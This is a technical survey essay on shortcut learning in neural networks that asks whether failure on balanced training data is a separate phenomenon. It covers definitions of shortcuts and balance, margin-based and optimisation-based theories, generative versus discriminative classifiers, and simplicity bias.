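# Shortcut learning and generalisation failure under balanced training data: are they one phenomenon or two?

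## What do shortcut learning, balanced data and generalisation failure mean?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model learns to rely on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The usual illustration is a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In Waterbirds, a dataset for studying the problem, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land (Dharmasiri, Yang et al., *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, 2025). A neural network can do well on these pictures from the background alone, but it will then tend to misclassify a duck on a lawn.

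Suppose the pictures are rearranged so that half of the birds of each kind appear in front of water and half in front of land. The background now carries no information about the kind of bird, and networks trained on these pictures often learn to rely on the bird instead, as one would expect. But training can also fail on balanced data like these. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports small networks that mostly failed on balanced data and often succeeded on imbalanced data.

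Generalisation failure under balanced training data may be shortcut learning in a setting where it is harder to recognise, or it may be a separate phenomenon. The answer depends partly on the facts and partly on what "shortcut" and "balanced" mean. Several definitions in current use decide the answer without any experiment.

### Features and ratios

The *core feature* is the one that determines the label in every setting of interest, here the shape of the bird. The *shortcut* is a feature that can predict the label in the training data but does not do so reliably elsewhere, here the background. A duck on a lake is an *agreeing* example, because the background points to the correct label, and a duck on a lawn is a *conflicting* one. (Dharmasiri and colleagues write "bias-aligning" and "bias-conflicting"; Chou and Hoang write "shortcut-consistent" and "anti-shortcut".)

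Chou and Hoang call the fraction of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label the *spurious ratio*, r. The idea is not limited to photographs. In one of their tasks, the input is a sequence of five integers, the label is whether their sum is even or odd, and the shortcut is whether the largest integer is even or odd. At r = 0.9, the largest integer has the same parity as the sum in nine out of ten training sequences.

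The *null ratio* is the value of r at which the shortcut carries no information about the label. For two equally frequent classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, it is 1/2. If a fraction a of the landbirds appears in front of land and a fraction b of the waterbirds in front of water, then r = (a + b)/2. The background is uninformative exactly when both kinds of bird appear in front of land equally often, so that a = 1 − b, which gives r = 1/2. For three equally frequent classes the null ratio is 1/3, provided that the shortcut's errors are split evenly between the other two classes.

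With two classes, r = 0 creates a perfect shortcut, because the background always indicates the wrong class and a model can predict the label by choosing the other one. The background is informative both above and below the null ratio, which is why Chou and Hoang trained on their three-class tasks at 0.15 and 0.50 as well as at 0.33.

### Loss, margin and memorisation

A network contains many adjustable values, called parameters. For each training example, the training program compares the network's output with the label and computes a *loss*, a number that is high for a wrong output and near zero for a confident, correct one. *Gradient descent* finds the small change to the parameters that would lower the average loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this thousands of times.

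A training example's influence on the parameters depends on its *margin* m, the distance by which it lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary (negative if it lies on the wrong side). For a standard two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), this influence scales with 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 for an example on the boundary, 0.993 for one that is confidently wrong (m = −5), and 0.007 for one that is confidently right (m = 5). Examples that the model already classifies correctly with a wide margin therefore have almost no effect on training.

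This procedure does not require the network to learn a rule. A large network can also *memorise*, fitting training examples one by one in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, note that a network with more parameters than it needs may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant feature. In Waterbirds, those examples are the 5% of birds in front of the wrong background. On balanced pictures, a network may memorise all of them. Training accuracy can reach 100% in both cases, so a perfect training score rules out neither shortcut learning nor a failure to generalise from balanced data.

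### The taxonomy of decision rules

Later definitions mostly build on *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. They treat a trained network as a decision rule that maps inputs to labels, and sort the possible rules into nested sets. Their example is a toy task of telling pictures of stars from those of moons.

The largest set contains every rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, even though both kinds of picture contain one. A smaller set within it contains the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these fail on new pictures from the same source (an *in-distribution test*), which Geirhos and colleagues call overfitting. The rules that pass form a still smaller set, which includes the shortcuts. Shortcuts fail on pictures that differ systematically from the training data (an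 *out-of-distribution test*). Only the intended solution, in the innermost set, passes every test.

In the toy data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned to classify them by location, and when Geirhos and colleagues controlled for location, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no in-distribution test could have distinguished them. In *Shortcuts*, a popular account published in The Gradient in 2020, three members of the same group add that nothing in the training setup gave a reason to expect the network to use shape, as people tend to.

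A network that classifies Waterbirds pictures by background gets about 95% of new pictures from the same source right but fails on pictures where bird and background conflict. Its rule is therefore a shortcut, if 95% counts as passing the in-distribution test. On balanced pictures, the same rule gets only half of the new pictures right, so it fails that test and counts as a non-solution. A network that has memorised the balanced pictures is an overfitting solution. Neither is a shortcut under the 2020 taxonomy, so a model that fails its in-distribution test after balanced training has not undergone shortcut learning.

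Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". The network has learned a rule that carries over to new cases, but it is the wrong rule. A network that has only memorised its training examples has no rule to carry over. "Generalisation failure" covers both cases, so the phrase is ambiguous unless one says which test the network failed.

### What later definitions change

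Steinmann and colleagues define shortcuts by the features a model uses rather than the tests a rule passes. They call a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. They distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds live near water) from those that sampling introduces, as when only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature.

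Here, relevance depends on the task. If someone wanted to classify the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the shortcut. Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon.

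On this definition, too, balancing a feature removes the shortcut that relies on it, but other shortcuts may remain. Pictures with a perfectly uninformative background may still carry the signature. A failure after training on such pictures could be shortcut learning on a feature that nobody has measured, so calling data "balanced" means little without naming the feature.

Formal definitions of shortcut learning from the last two years disagree in a way that affects whether the two phenomena are one. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcut learning to the training data. It arises when task-relevant factors u and irrelevant factors v are not independent in training, p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v), and the learned policy then relies on v. Under this definition, a failure that occurs when u and v are fully independent is not shortcut learning.

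*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that act on spoken or written instructions and camera images. It starts from a similar dependence between the instructed task and an irrelevant visual cue, then measures how often the robot follows the cue instead of the instruction. The experimenters give the instruction for task A with the cue for task B, and the shortcut rate is the percentage of trials in which the robot attempts task B. Attempting neither task is also a failure, but it does not count as taking the shortcut.

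*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines spurious features using conditional independence. A feature is spurious if, in training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. This works well when the core feature is noisy. But if the shape of the bird always determines the label, the background adds no information once the shape is known, so it does not count as spurious however closely it tracks the label. The information measure in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) has the same consequence. It is zero when the shortcut carries no information about the label, as it should be, but also when the core feature already carries all of that information. Both definitions therefore miss cases where a network uses a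 shortcut even though a perfect feature is available.

By contrast, the definition in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), by Li, Gai and Zhang, is too broad. They compare two features on pairs of inputs that share one feature and differ in the other, and call a feature a shortcut relative to another if the model's errors on these pairs show a stronger mistaken reliance on it. They prove that whenever a core feature exists and the model's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, some shortcut feature also exists. This can happen because the definition counts any two-valued property of the input as a feature, and an imperfect model's output is such a property unless the model always gives the same answer. By this standard every error is shortcut learning, including every failure under balanced data, so the term distinguishes little.

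To separate the two cases, a definition must distinguish a shortcut in the training data from a model's reliance on it. We can find out whether the data contain a shortcut by counting, but we have to test the model to find out whether its predictions depend on that shortcut. *Failure under balance* can then be a neutral name for failing to learn the core rule from data at the null ratio, whatever the cause.

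### Four meanings of "balanced"

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) defines *class-balancing* as training with equally many examples of each class, and *group-balancing* as training with equally many examples of each group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) instead use "groups" for the values of the shortcut alone, so balancing groups means using as many land pictures as water pictures. They point out that neither balancing classes nor balancing groups in this sense makes the label independent of the shortcut.

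The third meaning of "balanced" is independence. The fourth is quite different: several features predict the label equally well. The stars and moons are balanced in this sense because location predicts the label correctly every time, as shape does.

The table gives made-up counts for four sets of 2,000 bird pictures. Its last column shows the bias level, a measure from Dharmasiri and colleagues. The bias level is the largest value of P(a|y)/P(a) over all labels y and shortcut values a. It equals 1 when the background is independent of the label.

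| Training set | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | r | Bias level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, equal backgrounds | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Equal label–background groups | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unequal classes, independent background | 800 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unequal classes, informative background | 600 | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 0.50 | 1.43 |

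The first set has 1,000 birds of each kind and 1,000 pictures of each background, but the background still gives the right label 95% of the time. Real datasets look like this. UrbanCars, which consists of composite pictures of city cars and country cars, has 4,000 training images in each class. In the version where only the background is a shortcut, Dharmasiri and colleagues count 3,800 images in the largest group and 200 in the smallest. In Waterbirds, both the classes and the groups are unbalanced, and the groups range from 56 to 3,498 pictures.

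In the last set, r is 0.5 even though every bird in front of land is a landbird, so the null ratio of 1/2 applies only when the classes are equally frequent.

We can make the label y independent of the background z in the first set by discarding agreeing pictures, duplicating conflicting ones, or weighting each example by P(y)P(z)/P(y, z), a formula that Schrouff and colleagues give. The weight is about 0.53 for an agreeing picture and 10 for a conflicting one. Unless stated otherwise, "balanced" means data at the null ratio.

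### What an in-distribution test can detect

Accuracy on an in-distribution test is a weighted average:

in-distribution accuracy = r × (accuracy on agreeing examples) + (1 − r) × (accuracy on conflicting examples)

At r = 0.95, a network that relies entirely on the background scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%. Its complete failure on conflicting examples lowers its accuracy by five points, which is easy to overlook or to attribute to hard pictures.

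At the null ratio for two classes, both weights are 1/2, so in-distribution accuracy is the plain average of accuracy on agreeing and conflicting examples. The background rule scores 50%. A network with 60% accuracy on conflicting examples cannot exceed 80% overall, even if it gets every agreeing example right. If its accuracy on agreeing examples is also 60%, it scores 60% overall, and its failure on conflicting examples is an equally large in-distribution failure. There is no separate out-of-distribution problem to explain, because half of the training data are conflicting examples.

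Average accuracy does not show which failure occurred. A network that follows the background gets 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones, while a network that guesses gets 50% on both, so both networks average 50%. Chou and Hoang test 2,048 agreeing and 2,048 conflicting examples separately. They stress that accuracy near zero on the conflicting set indicates reliance on the shortcut, whereas a model that had learned no rule would score near chance.

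## Why does a model use a shortcut when a perfect feature is available?

In Waterbirds, the bird's shape always predicts the label and the background predicts it 95% of the time, yet networks often rely on the background. The usual explanation is that the shortcut adds information, which is true when the core feature is noisy. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives an example in which the core feature and the shortcut each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise. The most accurate classifier then uses both features and weights each by the inverse of its noise variance. As the noise in the core feature goes to zero, so does the shortcut's share of the weight, so when the core feature is perfect, using the shortcut doesn't improve accuracy.

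Another explanation is that networks tend to learn simple features over complex ones. If shape and location both predict the label perfectly, as they did for the stars and moons, a network may learn whichever is easier and then have no errors left to correct. But a network that learns only the background in Waterbirds still gets 5% of its training pictures wrong. It could remove those errors by learning to recognise birds, and it is unclear why it so often removes them in some other way.

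### Five constraints that make a task easy

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for tasks so easy that none of the familiar explanations applied. They imposed five constraints, each of which rules out one cause of failure.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully predictive core feature | A classifier that uses only the core feature makes no errors | The shortcut adds information |
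| Stable core feature | The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing | The test animals are harder to see |
| Conditional independence | Among pictures with the same label, the background is unrelated to the details of the animal | The model exploits a pattern that links animal and background |
| Two-valued shortcut | The shortcut is a single number that takes two values in training | Many weak shortcuts add up to a perfect one |
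| Separate features | Core feature and shortcut occupy different parts of the input | The model cannot use one without the other |

They built one such task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The core features were random combinations of the pixels, and there were enough of them for a linear classifier to separate the classes without error. The shortcut was one extra number, +B or −B, that imitated a background colour. In the test data, it always matched the wrong class. The classifier's test accuracy fell progressively as r rose from 0.5 to 1 in training.

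This experiment used the *max-margin classifier*. Among all linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1 (here, the label times the classifier's output), it has the weight vector with the smallest *norm*, or length. It matters because, as Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018, gradient descent on the standard loss approaches the max-margin decision boundary if it runs for ever on training data that a linear classifier can separate.

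The failure does not occur in the simplest dataset, where the core feature equals the label and the shortcut equals the label on agreeing examples and its opposite on conflicting ones. With weight w_c on the core feature and w_s on the shortcut, agreeing examples have margin w_c + w_s and conflicting ones have margin w_c − w_s. Setting w_c = 1 and w_s = 0 gives every example a margin of 1. With any positive w_s, keeping that margin on conflicting examples would require raising w_c to 1 + w_s, which increases the norm. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the shortcut zero weight, even if only one example in a million conflicts.

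### Geometric skew

In real data, unlike this toy dataset, some examples are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of examples, both in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they take the growth as given. The conflicting group is small, so it contains few hard examples, and a classifier can fit it with a much smaller norm than the whole dataset needs. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a *geometric skew*.

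A small calculation shows why the gap favours the shortcut. Suppose every conflicting example has a core value of 1 in the direction of its label, while the hardest agreeing example has only 0.2. A classifier using only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give the hard example a margin of 1. With weights of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the shortcut, both kinds of example reach a margin of 1 (0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 and 1.67 − 0.67), and the norm is only 1.80 instead of 5. If the bird in the hard example later appears in front of the wrong background, its margin is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier gets it wrong.

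Their first theorem turns this into bounds. Let κ be the norm needed to fit the conflicting examples divided by the norm needed to fit all of them, in both cases using only the core features. For B = 1, and leaving out small correction terms, the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1.

At κ = 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut in an example where it agrees with the label lowers the margin by twice that weight, enough to take a margin of 1 down to −0.2. At κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The lower bound is informative only when κ is below 1/4, so the theorem does not show whether the weight is large or small across a wide middle range of κ.

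As r approaches 0.5, the conflicting group grows, κ rises towards 1 and the upper bound falls towards zero. But equal group sizes do not guarantee that κ reaches 1. In a small balanced dataset, chance may put most of the hard examples in one group, which leaves some geometric skew.

The geometric argument also extends to features that are uncorrelated with the label, if we relax the last constraint. Suppose the input consists of two numbers, c and c + s, where c is the label and s is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. The second number always has the same sign as the label, so the max-margin classifier uses both numbers, and its output depends on s. To reproduce this effect with images, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of CIFAR-10 images regardless of the label. When they made the line brighter at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, dropped by at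 least 27%.

In another experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and the rest had a green one, with no correlation between tint and label. Accuracy dropped by 20% or more when all the test pictures were green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. The networks failed even though tint was balanced across the labels in training, but only when the tint of the test pictures changed. This differs from failing on new examples of the same kind.

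### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can pick up a shortcut even in the simplest dataset, which has no geometric skew, because nobody trains for ever. For the loss e^(−m), very small steps and B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training process exactly. After training time t,

w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2rt)

w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − r)t).

These are the margins on agreeing and conflicting examples. At r = 0.9, the ratio w_s/w_c is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. At r = 0.6, the ratio is only 0.04 at t = 100, and at r = 0.5 it is zero throughout.

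At the start of training, all examples have the same influence, so the shortcut weight grows in proportion to 2r − 1, the surplus of agreeing over conflicting examples. As the margins grow, every example's influence shrinks exponentially, and the shortcut weight levels off at ½ ln(r/(1 − r)), which is 1.10 at r = 0.9. The shortcut then loses importance only because the core weight keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of unequal group sizes a *statistical skew*. Their second theorem extends the result to every easy dataset without a geometric skew, and its upper and lower bounds on the ratio of shortcut to core weight are both zero at r = 0.5.

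In this toy dataset, the leftover weight causes no errors by itself, because conflicting examples have a positive margin from the first step. But at r = 0.9 and t = 10,000, a shortcut about eight times as strong as in training would outweigh the core feature and cause errors on those examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect in neural networks using data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They made two copies of a set of images, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it conflicted, and then duplicated the agreeing copy until the ratio was ten to one. Duplicates add weight to a group without adding harder examples. A fully connected network on the digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the shortcut when trained on the ten-to-one data than on the original two copies.

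When both skews are absent, linear classifiers in these tasks ignore the shortcut. The theory therefore predicts success on balanced data if the hard examples are evenly spread and a linear classifier can use the core feature. Chou and Hoang's parity task does not meet the second condition, because no linear function of five integers separates even sums from odd ones. Nagarajan and colleagues also conclude that shortcut learning has no single mechanism even in the easiest tasks, which makes it harder to treat shortcut learning as one phenomenon and failure on balanced data as another.

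### When a classifier fits noise instead of the core feature

A model can put positive weight on the shortcut without making errors. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to the earlier theory in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their example, which has 1,000 training examples and 200 input dimensions, a linear classifier uses the shortcut and still gets every test example right. They therefore ask when the shortcut outweighs the core feature.

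Their inputs have the form (Bz, y, δ). The label y, which is also the core feature, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the shortcut z equals y with probability r. The remaining d − 2 numbers, δ, are random noise unrelated to the label. In the main simulation, d = 300 and B = 10, so the shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples at r = 0.9 and tested it on 1,000 at r = 0.1.

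The model classified every training example correctly, with a final loss of about 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck at a high loss. But test accuracy stayed below 40%. It was about 90% on agreeing examples and about 30% on conflicting ones. At the original r of 0.9, these figures would give an in-distribution accuracy of about 84%, and the failure would look mild.

The model scored 100% on conflicting training examples but 30% on new ones, which shows that it used the shortcut for the agreeing examples and memorised the conflicting ones through their noise. This combination makes the model a useful mixed case for finding criteria that distinguish the two failures. The model had fewer parameters than training examples, so it did not need excess parameters to do this. A two-layer neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with d = 100, also stayed below 40% on the test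 data.

The classifier fits agreeing examples with the shortcut and conflicting examples with noise because, again, this gives a smaller norm than using the core feature. A shortcut weight of 1/B gives agreeing examples a margin of 1 and conflicting examples a margin of −1, so the noise must add 2 to the margin of each conflicting example. In a space with many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The classifier can therefore multiply each conflicting example's noise vector by its label, add up the results, and use a small multiple of the sum as its weights on the noise. This raises the margin of each conflicting example, whose own noise vector is in the sum, and barely changes the margins of agreeing examples. With k conflicting examples, the squared norm is about 4k/d + 1/B². For k = 10, d = 300 and B = 10, that is roughly 0.14, compared with 1 for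 a classifier that uses only the core feature.

A classifier that relies mainly on the core feature can exploit noise too, so this comparison does not settle the matter. The main theorem of Puli and colleagues covers all such competitors. It states that the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut a larger say than the core feature (B·w_z > w_y, where w_z and w_y are the weights on the shortcut and the core feature), with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if

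- the number of training examples n exceeds some constant
- fewer than a tenth of the examples conflict (0 < k < n/10)
- d is at least a constant times k·log(3n)
- B is larger than a constant times √(d/k).

Accuracy on new conflicting examples is then at most 50%, because their average margin is w_y − B·w_z, which is negative.

The theorem does not formally cover the simulation that motivates it. At r = 0.9, about 100 of the 1,000 examples conflict, which is right at the theorem's limit. Puli and colleagues need r to be about 0.99 to meet that condition with high probability for a dataset of this size. The constants in the proof are also very loose, and for 100 conflicting examples they would require several billion dimensions instead of 300. The simulation shows that the failure occurs, and the theorem explains it in a more extreme setting. Slow convergence of the kind that Nagarajan and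 colleagues describe could also contribute in settings between the two. Puli and colleagues are suitably cautious in the published abstract, writing only that the preference for large margins "may be unsuitable" for tasks with a perfect core feature.

The theorem assumes that the conflicting group is small, so it does not cover balanced data. At the null ratio, half of the examples conflict with the shortcut. Using the shortcut would help one half exactly as much as it hurt the other, and the model would have to use noise to fit the 500 conflicting examples out of 1,000. The argument for using the shortcut therefore no longer works, but the theorem does not guarantee that training finds the core feature instead.

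The method of balancing the data also matters. The max-margin classifier depends on which distinct examples the data contain, not on their weights. Puli and colleagues point out that weighting the examples therefore leaves that classifier unchanged, so a model trained for long enough on weighted data may still rely on the shortcut. Discarding agreeing examples does change the classifier, but the smaller dataset is easier to memorise. A failure on data balanced by weighting can therefore be ordinary shortcut learning, even though the weighted r is exactly 1/2.

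### Losses that even out the margins

If models use the shortcut because training favours a large minimum margin, then training that favours a different property should reduce shortcut use. One candidate is equal margins. The core feature alone can give every training example the same margin, whereas a model that combines the shortcut with noise tends to give larger margins to examples where the shortcut agrees with the label than to examples where it conflicts. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear task with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier with exactly equal positive margins uses only the core feature. This is because equal margins impose one equation per example, and a classifier that relies on random noise has almost no chance of satisfying them all.

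They propose four *margin-control* losses, which penalise margins that are too large as well as margins that are too small:

- *σ-damp* feeds m(1 − σ(m/T)) into the standard loss in place of the margin m, where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and T is a setting. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- *σ-stitch* follows the standard loss up to a chosen margin and then its mirror image, so the loss rises again.
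- *marg-log* adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + f²), where f is the model's output.
- *Spectral decoupling*, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for other reasons, adds a penalty proportional to f².

The same type of linear model reached perfect or near-perfect test accuracy when trained with these losses on the same simulated data, with r unchanged.

Puli and colleagues then compared the losses on three standard datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model is least accurate. When they used group labels to choose the settings, the standard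 loss scored 70.8% on Waterbirds, 72.8% on CelebA and 60.1% on CivilComments, while the four new losses scored 76–81%, 79–83% and 68–70%. Without group labels, the largest gain was on CelebA, from 57.5% to between 70% and 77%.

These results support the margin account less directly than the simulation does. Each figure averages only two seeds, and the new losses had extra settings for each class. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the standard loss's results by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both keep margins from growing, which would fit their account, but they infer this from loss curves. Uneven margins are unlikely to be the whole explanation because, according to a later analysis, kernel methods rely on shortcuts even when margins are controlled.

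They did train one model without the shortcut, on CelebA pictures with all four groups cut to the same size. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 89%, and many of its apparent errors were on mislabelled pictures. That run used σ-damp, and they left a comparison with the standard loss on balanced data to future work.

### Generative classifiers

A more radical change is to reverse the direction of prediction. Ordinary classifiers are *discriminative*, which means they estimate the probability of the label given the input, p(y|x). A *generative classifier* estimates the probability of the input given each label, p(x|y), and chooses the label that makes the input most probable, after adjusting for how common each label is. To model a picture of a duck on a lake, a generative classifier has to account for the duck as well as the lake.

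Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this idea on the three datasets above and two others, Camelyon17 (tissue slides, with a new hospital at test time) and FMoW (satellite images from different regions and years). For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, and chose the label that gave the smallest error in removing it. For text, they trained a language model with the label placed before each comment and chose the label that made the comment most probable. They trained every model from scratch and selected settings by in-distribution accuracy.

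| Benchmark | Discriminative, in-distribution | Discriminative, shifted or worst group | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted or worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

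The discriminative columns show results for models trained with the standard loss. On CelebA, a discriminative method that sampled the classes equally reached 68.9%, which nearly eliminates the generative advantage. The image models also differ in size: the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network has 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, but that does not make the architectures equivalent.

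On CivilComments, Li and colleagues matched the architecture and number of parameters and changed only the training objective. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the discriminative objective and 61.4% with the generative one. Training the discriminative model to also predict the text, without conditioning on the label, left it at 35.4%. This is their cleanest comparison, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%, and the matched discriminative model was much weaker than the one in the table.

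They also measured how strongly each example pushed on the parameters during training. In the discriminative model, the push from majority examples soon vanished, as expected once the model classifies them confidently. In the generative model, the push remained similar between majority and minority examples and rose slightly over time.

Li and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation with r = 0.9, comparing logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. When features are independent, LDA weights each one by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. The core feature was the label plus noise with standard deviation 0.15. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, LDA did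 worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

The formula for LDA's weights explains the change. With plenty of data and a core feature whose standard deviation is 0.15, a typical core value contributes 2/0.15² ≈ 89 to the decision, while the shortcut contributes about 4.4 whatever its scale B. At a standard deviation of 0.6, the core feature contributes only about 5.6. LDA avoids the shortcut when the core feature is far more consistent, but no longer does so when the core feature becomes noisy.

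Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite pattern. They trained a discriminative network of 17,410 parameters and a generative one of 18,440 on the same simulated data at r = 0.9, with the same optimiser. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every data size, and the generative network fell to near chance as the number of noise dimensions increased. A comparison of two small transformers gave the same ranking.

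They then rewrote film reviews so that positive ones mostly used Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly Shakespearean English. When style and sentiment agreed 90% of the time, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT, a discriminative model. Generative GPT-2 also had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size on CivilComments.

Kasa and colleagues argue that LDA has an unfair advantage over logistic regression because it has an exact solution and its assumptions match the data. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the shortcut in Li and colleagues' simulation takes only two values and does not follow the bell curve that LDA assumes. Their generative network also assumes bell curves, so a poor fit to the data may explain part of its failure. On present evidence, generative training does not reliably prevent shortcut learning,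 although the choice of objective can make it more or less severe.

Shortcut learning depends on optimisation as well as data. In Puli and colleagues' simulation, models trained on the same data either relied on the shortcut or ignored it, depending on the loss. In Nagarajan and colleagues' simplest dataset, the degree of reliance depended on how long training ran. The correlation in the data makes the shortcut useful during training, and the optimisation determines how much the finished model depends on it. Evidence that optimisation causes a failure on balanced data is therefore not enough to show that the failure is something other than shortcut learning.

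## Why are some features learned before others?

Training slows down as errors disappear, so the order in which a network learns features affects which ones it ends up using. Once a network trained on Waterbirds confidently uses backgrounds to classify the pictures where bird and background match, those pictures influence training too little for it to learn much from the birds in them. Pezeshki and colleagues, who proposed the spectral decoupling penalty, called this *gradient starvation* in 2021. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation Pezeshki and colleagues studied as one where minimising the standard loss captures some predictive features and misses others.

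Gradient starvation explains why an early lead can last, but not which feature gets it. The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, a preference for simple features over complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form. The experimenters trained several types of network on data in which one simple feature and some more complex ones all predicted the label perfectly. They then randomised features in the test data and measured how well the networks still ranked examples of one class above examples of the other. Randomising all the complex features left the score at a perfect 1.00, while randomising only the simplest feature lowered it to about 0.5, which is chance.

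These experiments require data with clearly identifiable features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" had no general and rigorous definition, so earlier work relied on partly artificial images.

Simplicity bias is also broader than shortcut learning. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that it can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group of examples is more complex for the model than another. Even if simplicity bias causes a failure on balanced data, then, the failure is not necessarily a case of shortcut learning.

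### Features that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared features under equal conditions in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Their training pictures showed simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of these features was enough to predict which of three classes a picture belonged to. All the triangles might be small and red, for example, and all the squares medium-sized and green. The test pictures included every combination of features, so a network's predictions showed which feature it had learned.

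Networks of three types relied mainly on colour. When colour defined the correct answer, their accuracy on the test pictures was close to 100%. When any other feature defined it, a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored 33.3%, which is chance for three classes. A ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking varied little across ten random initialisations.

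On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these features fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures in which all three varied together, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect the networks also used another, unlabelled shortcut. Balancing the three known features would not have removed such a shortcut.

They explain the ranking by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest description of a feature. According to earlier theoretical work, far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. Their estimates of the features' complexity correlated well with the observed ranking.

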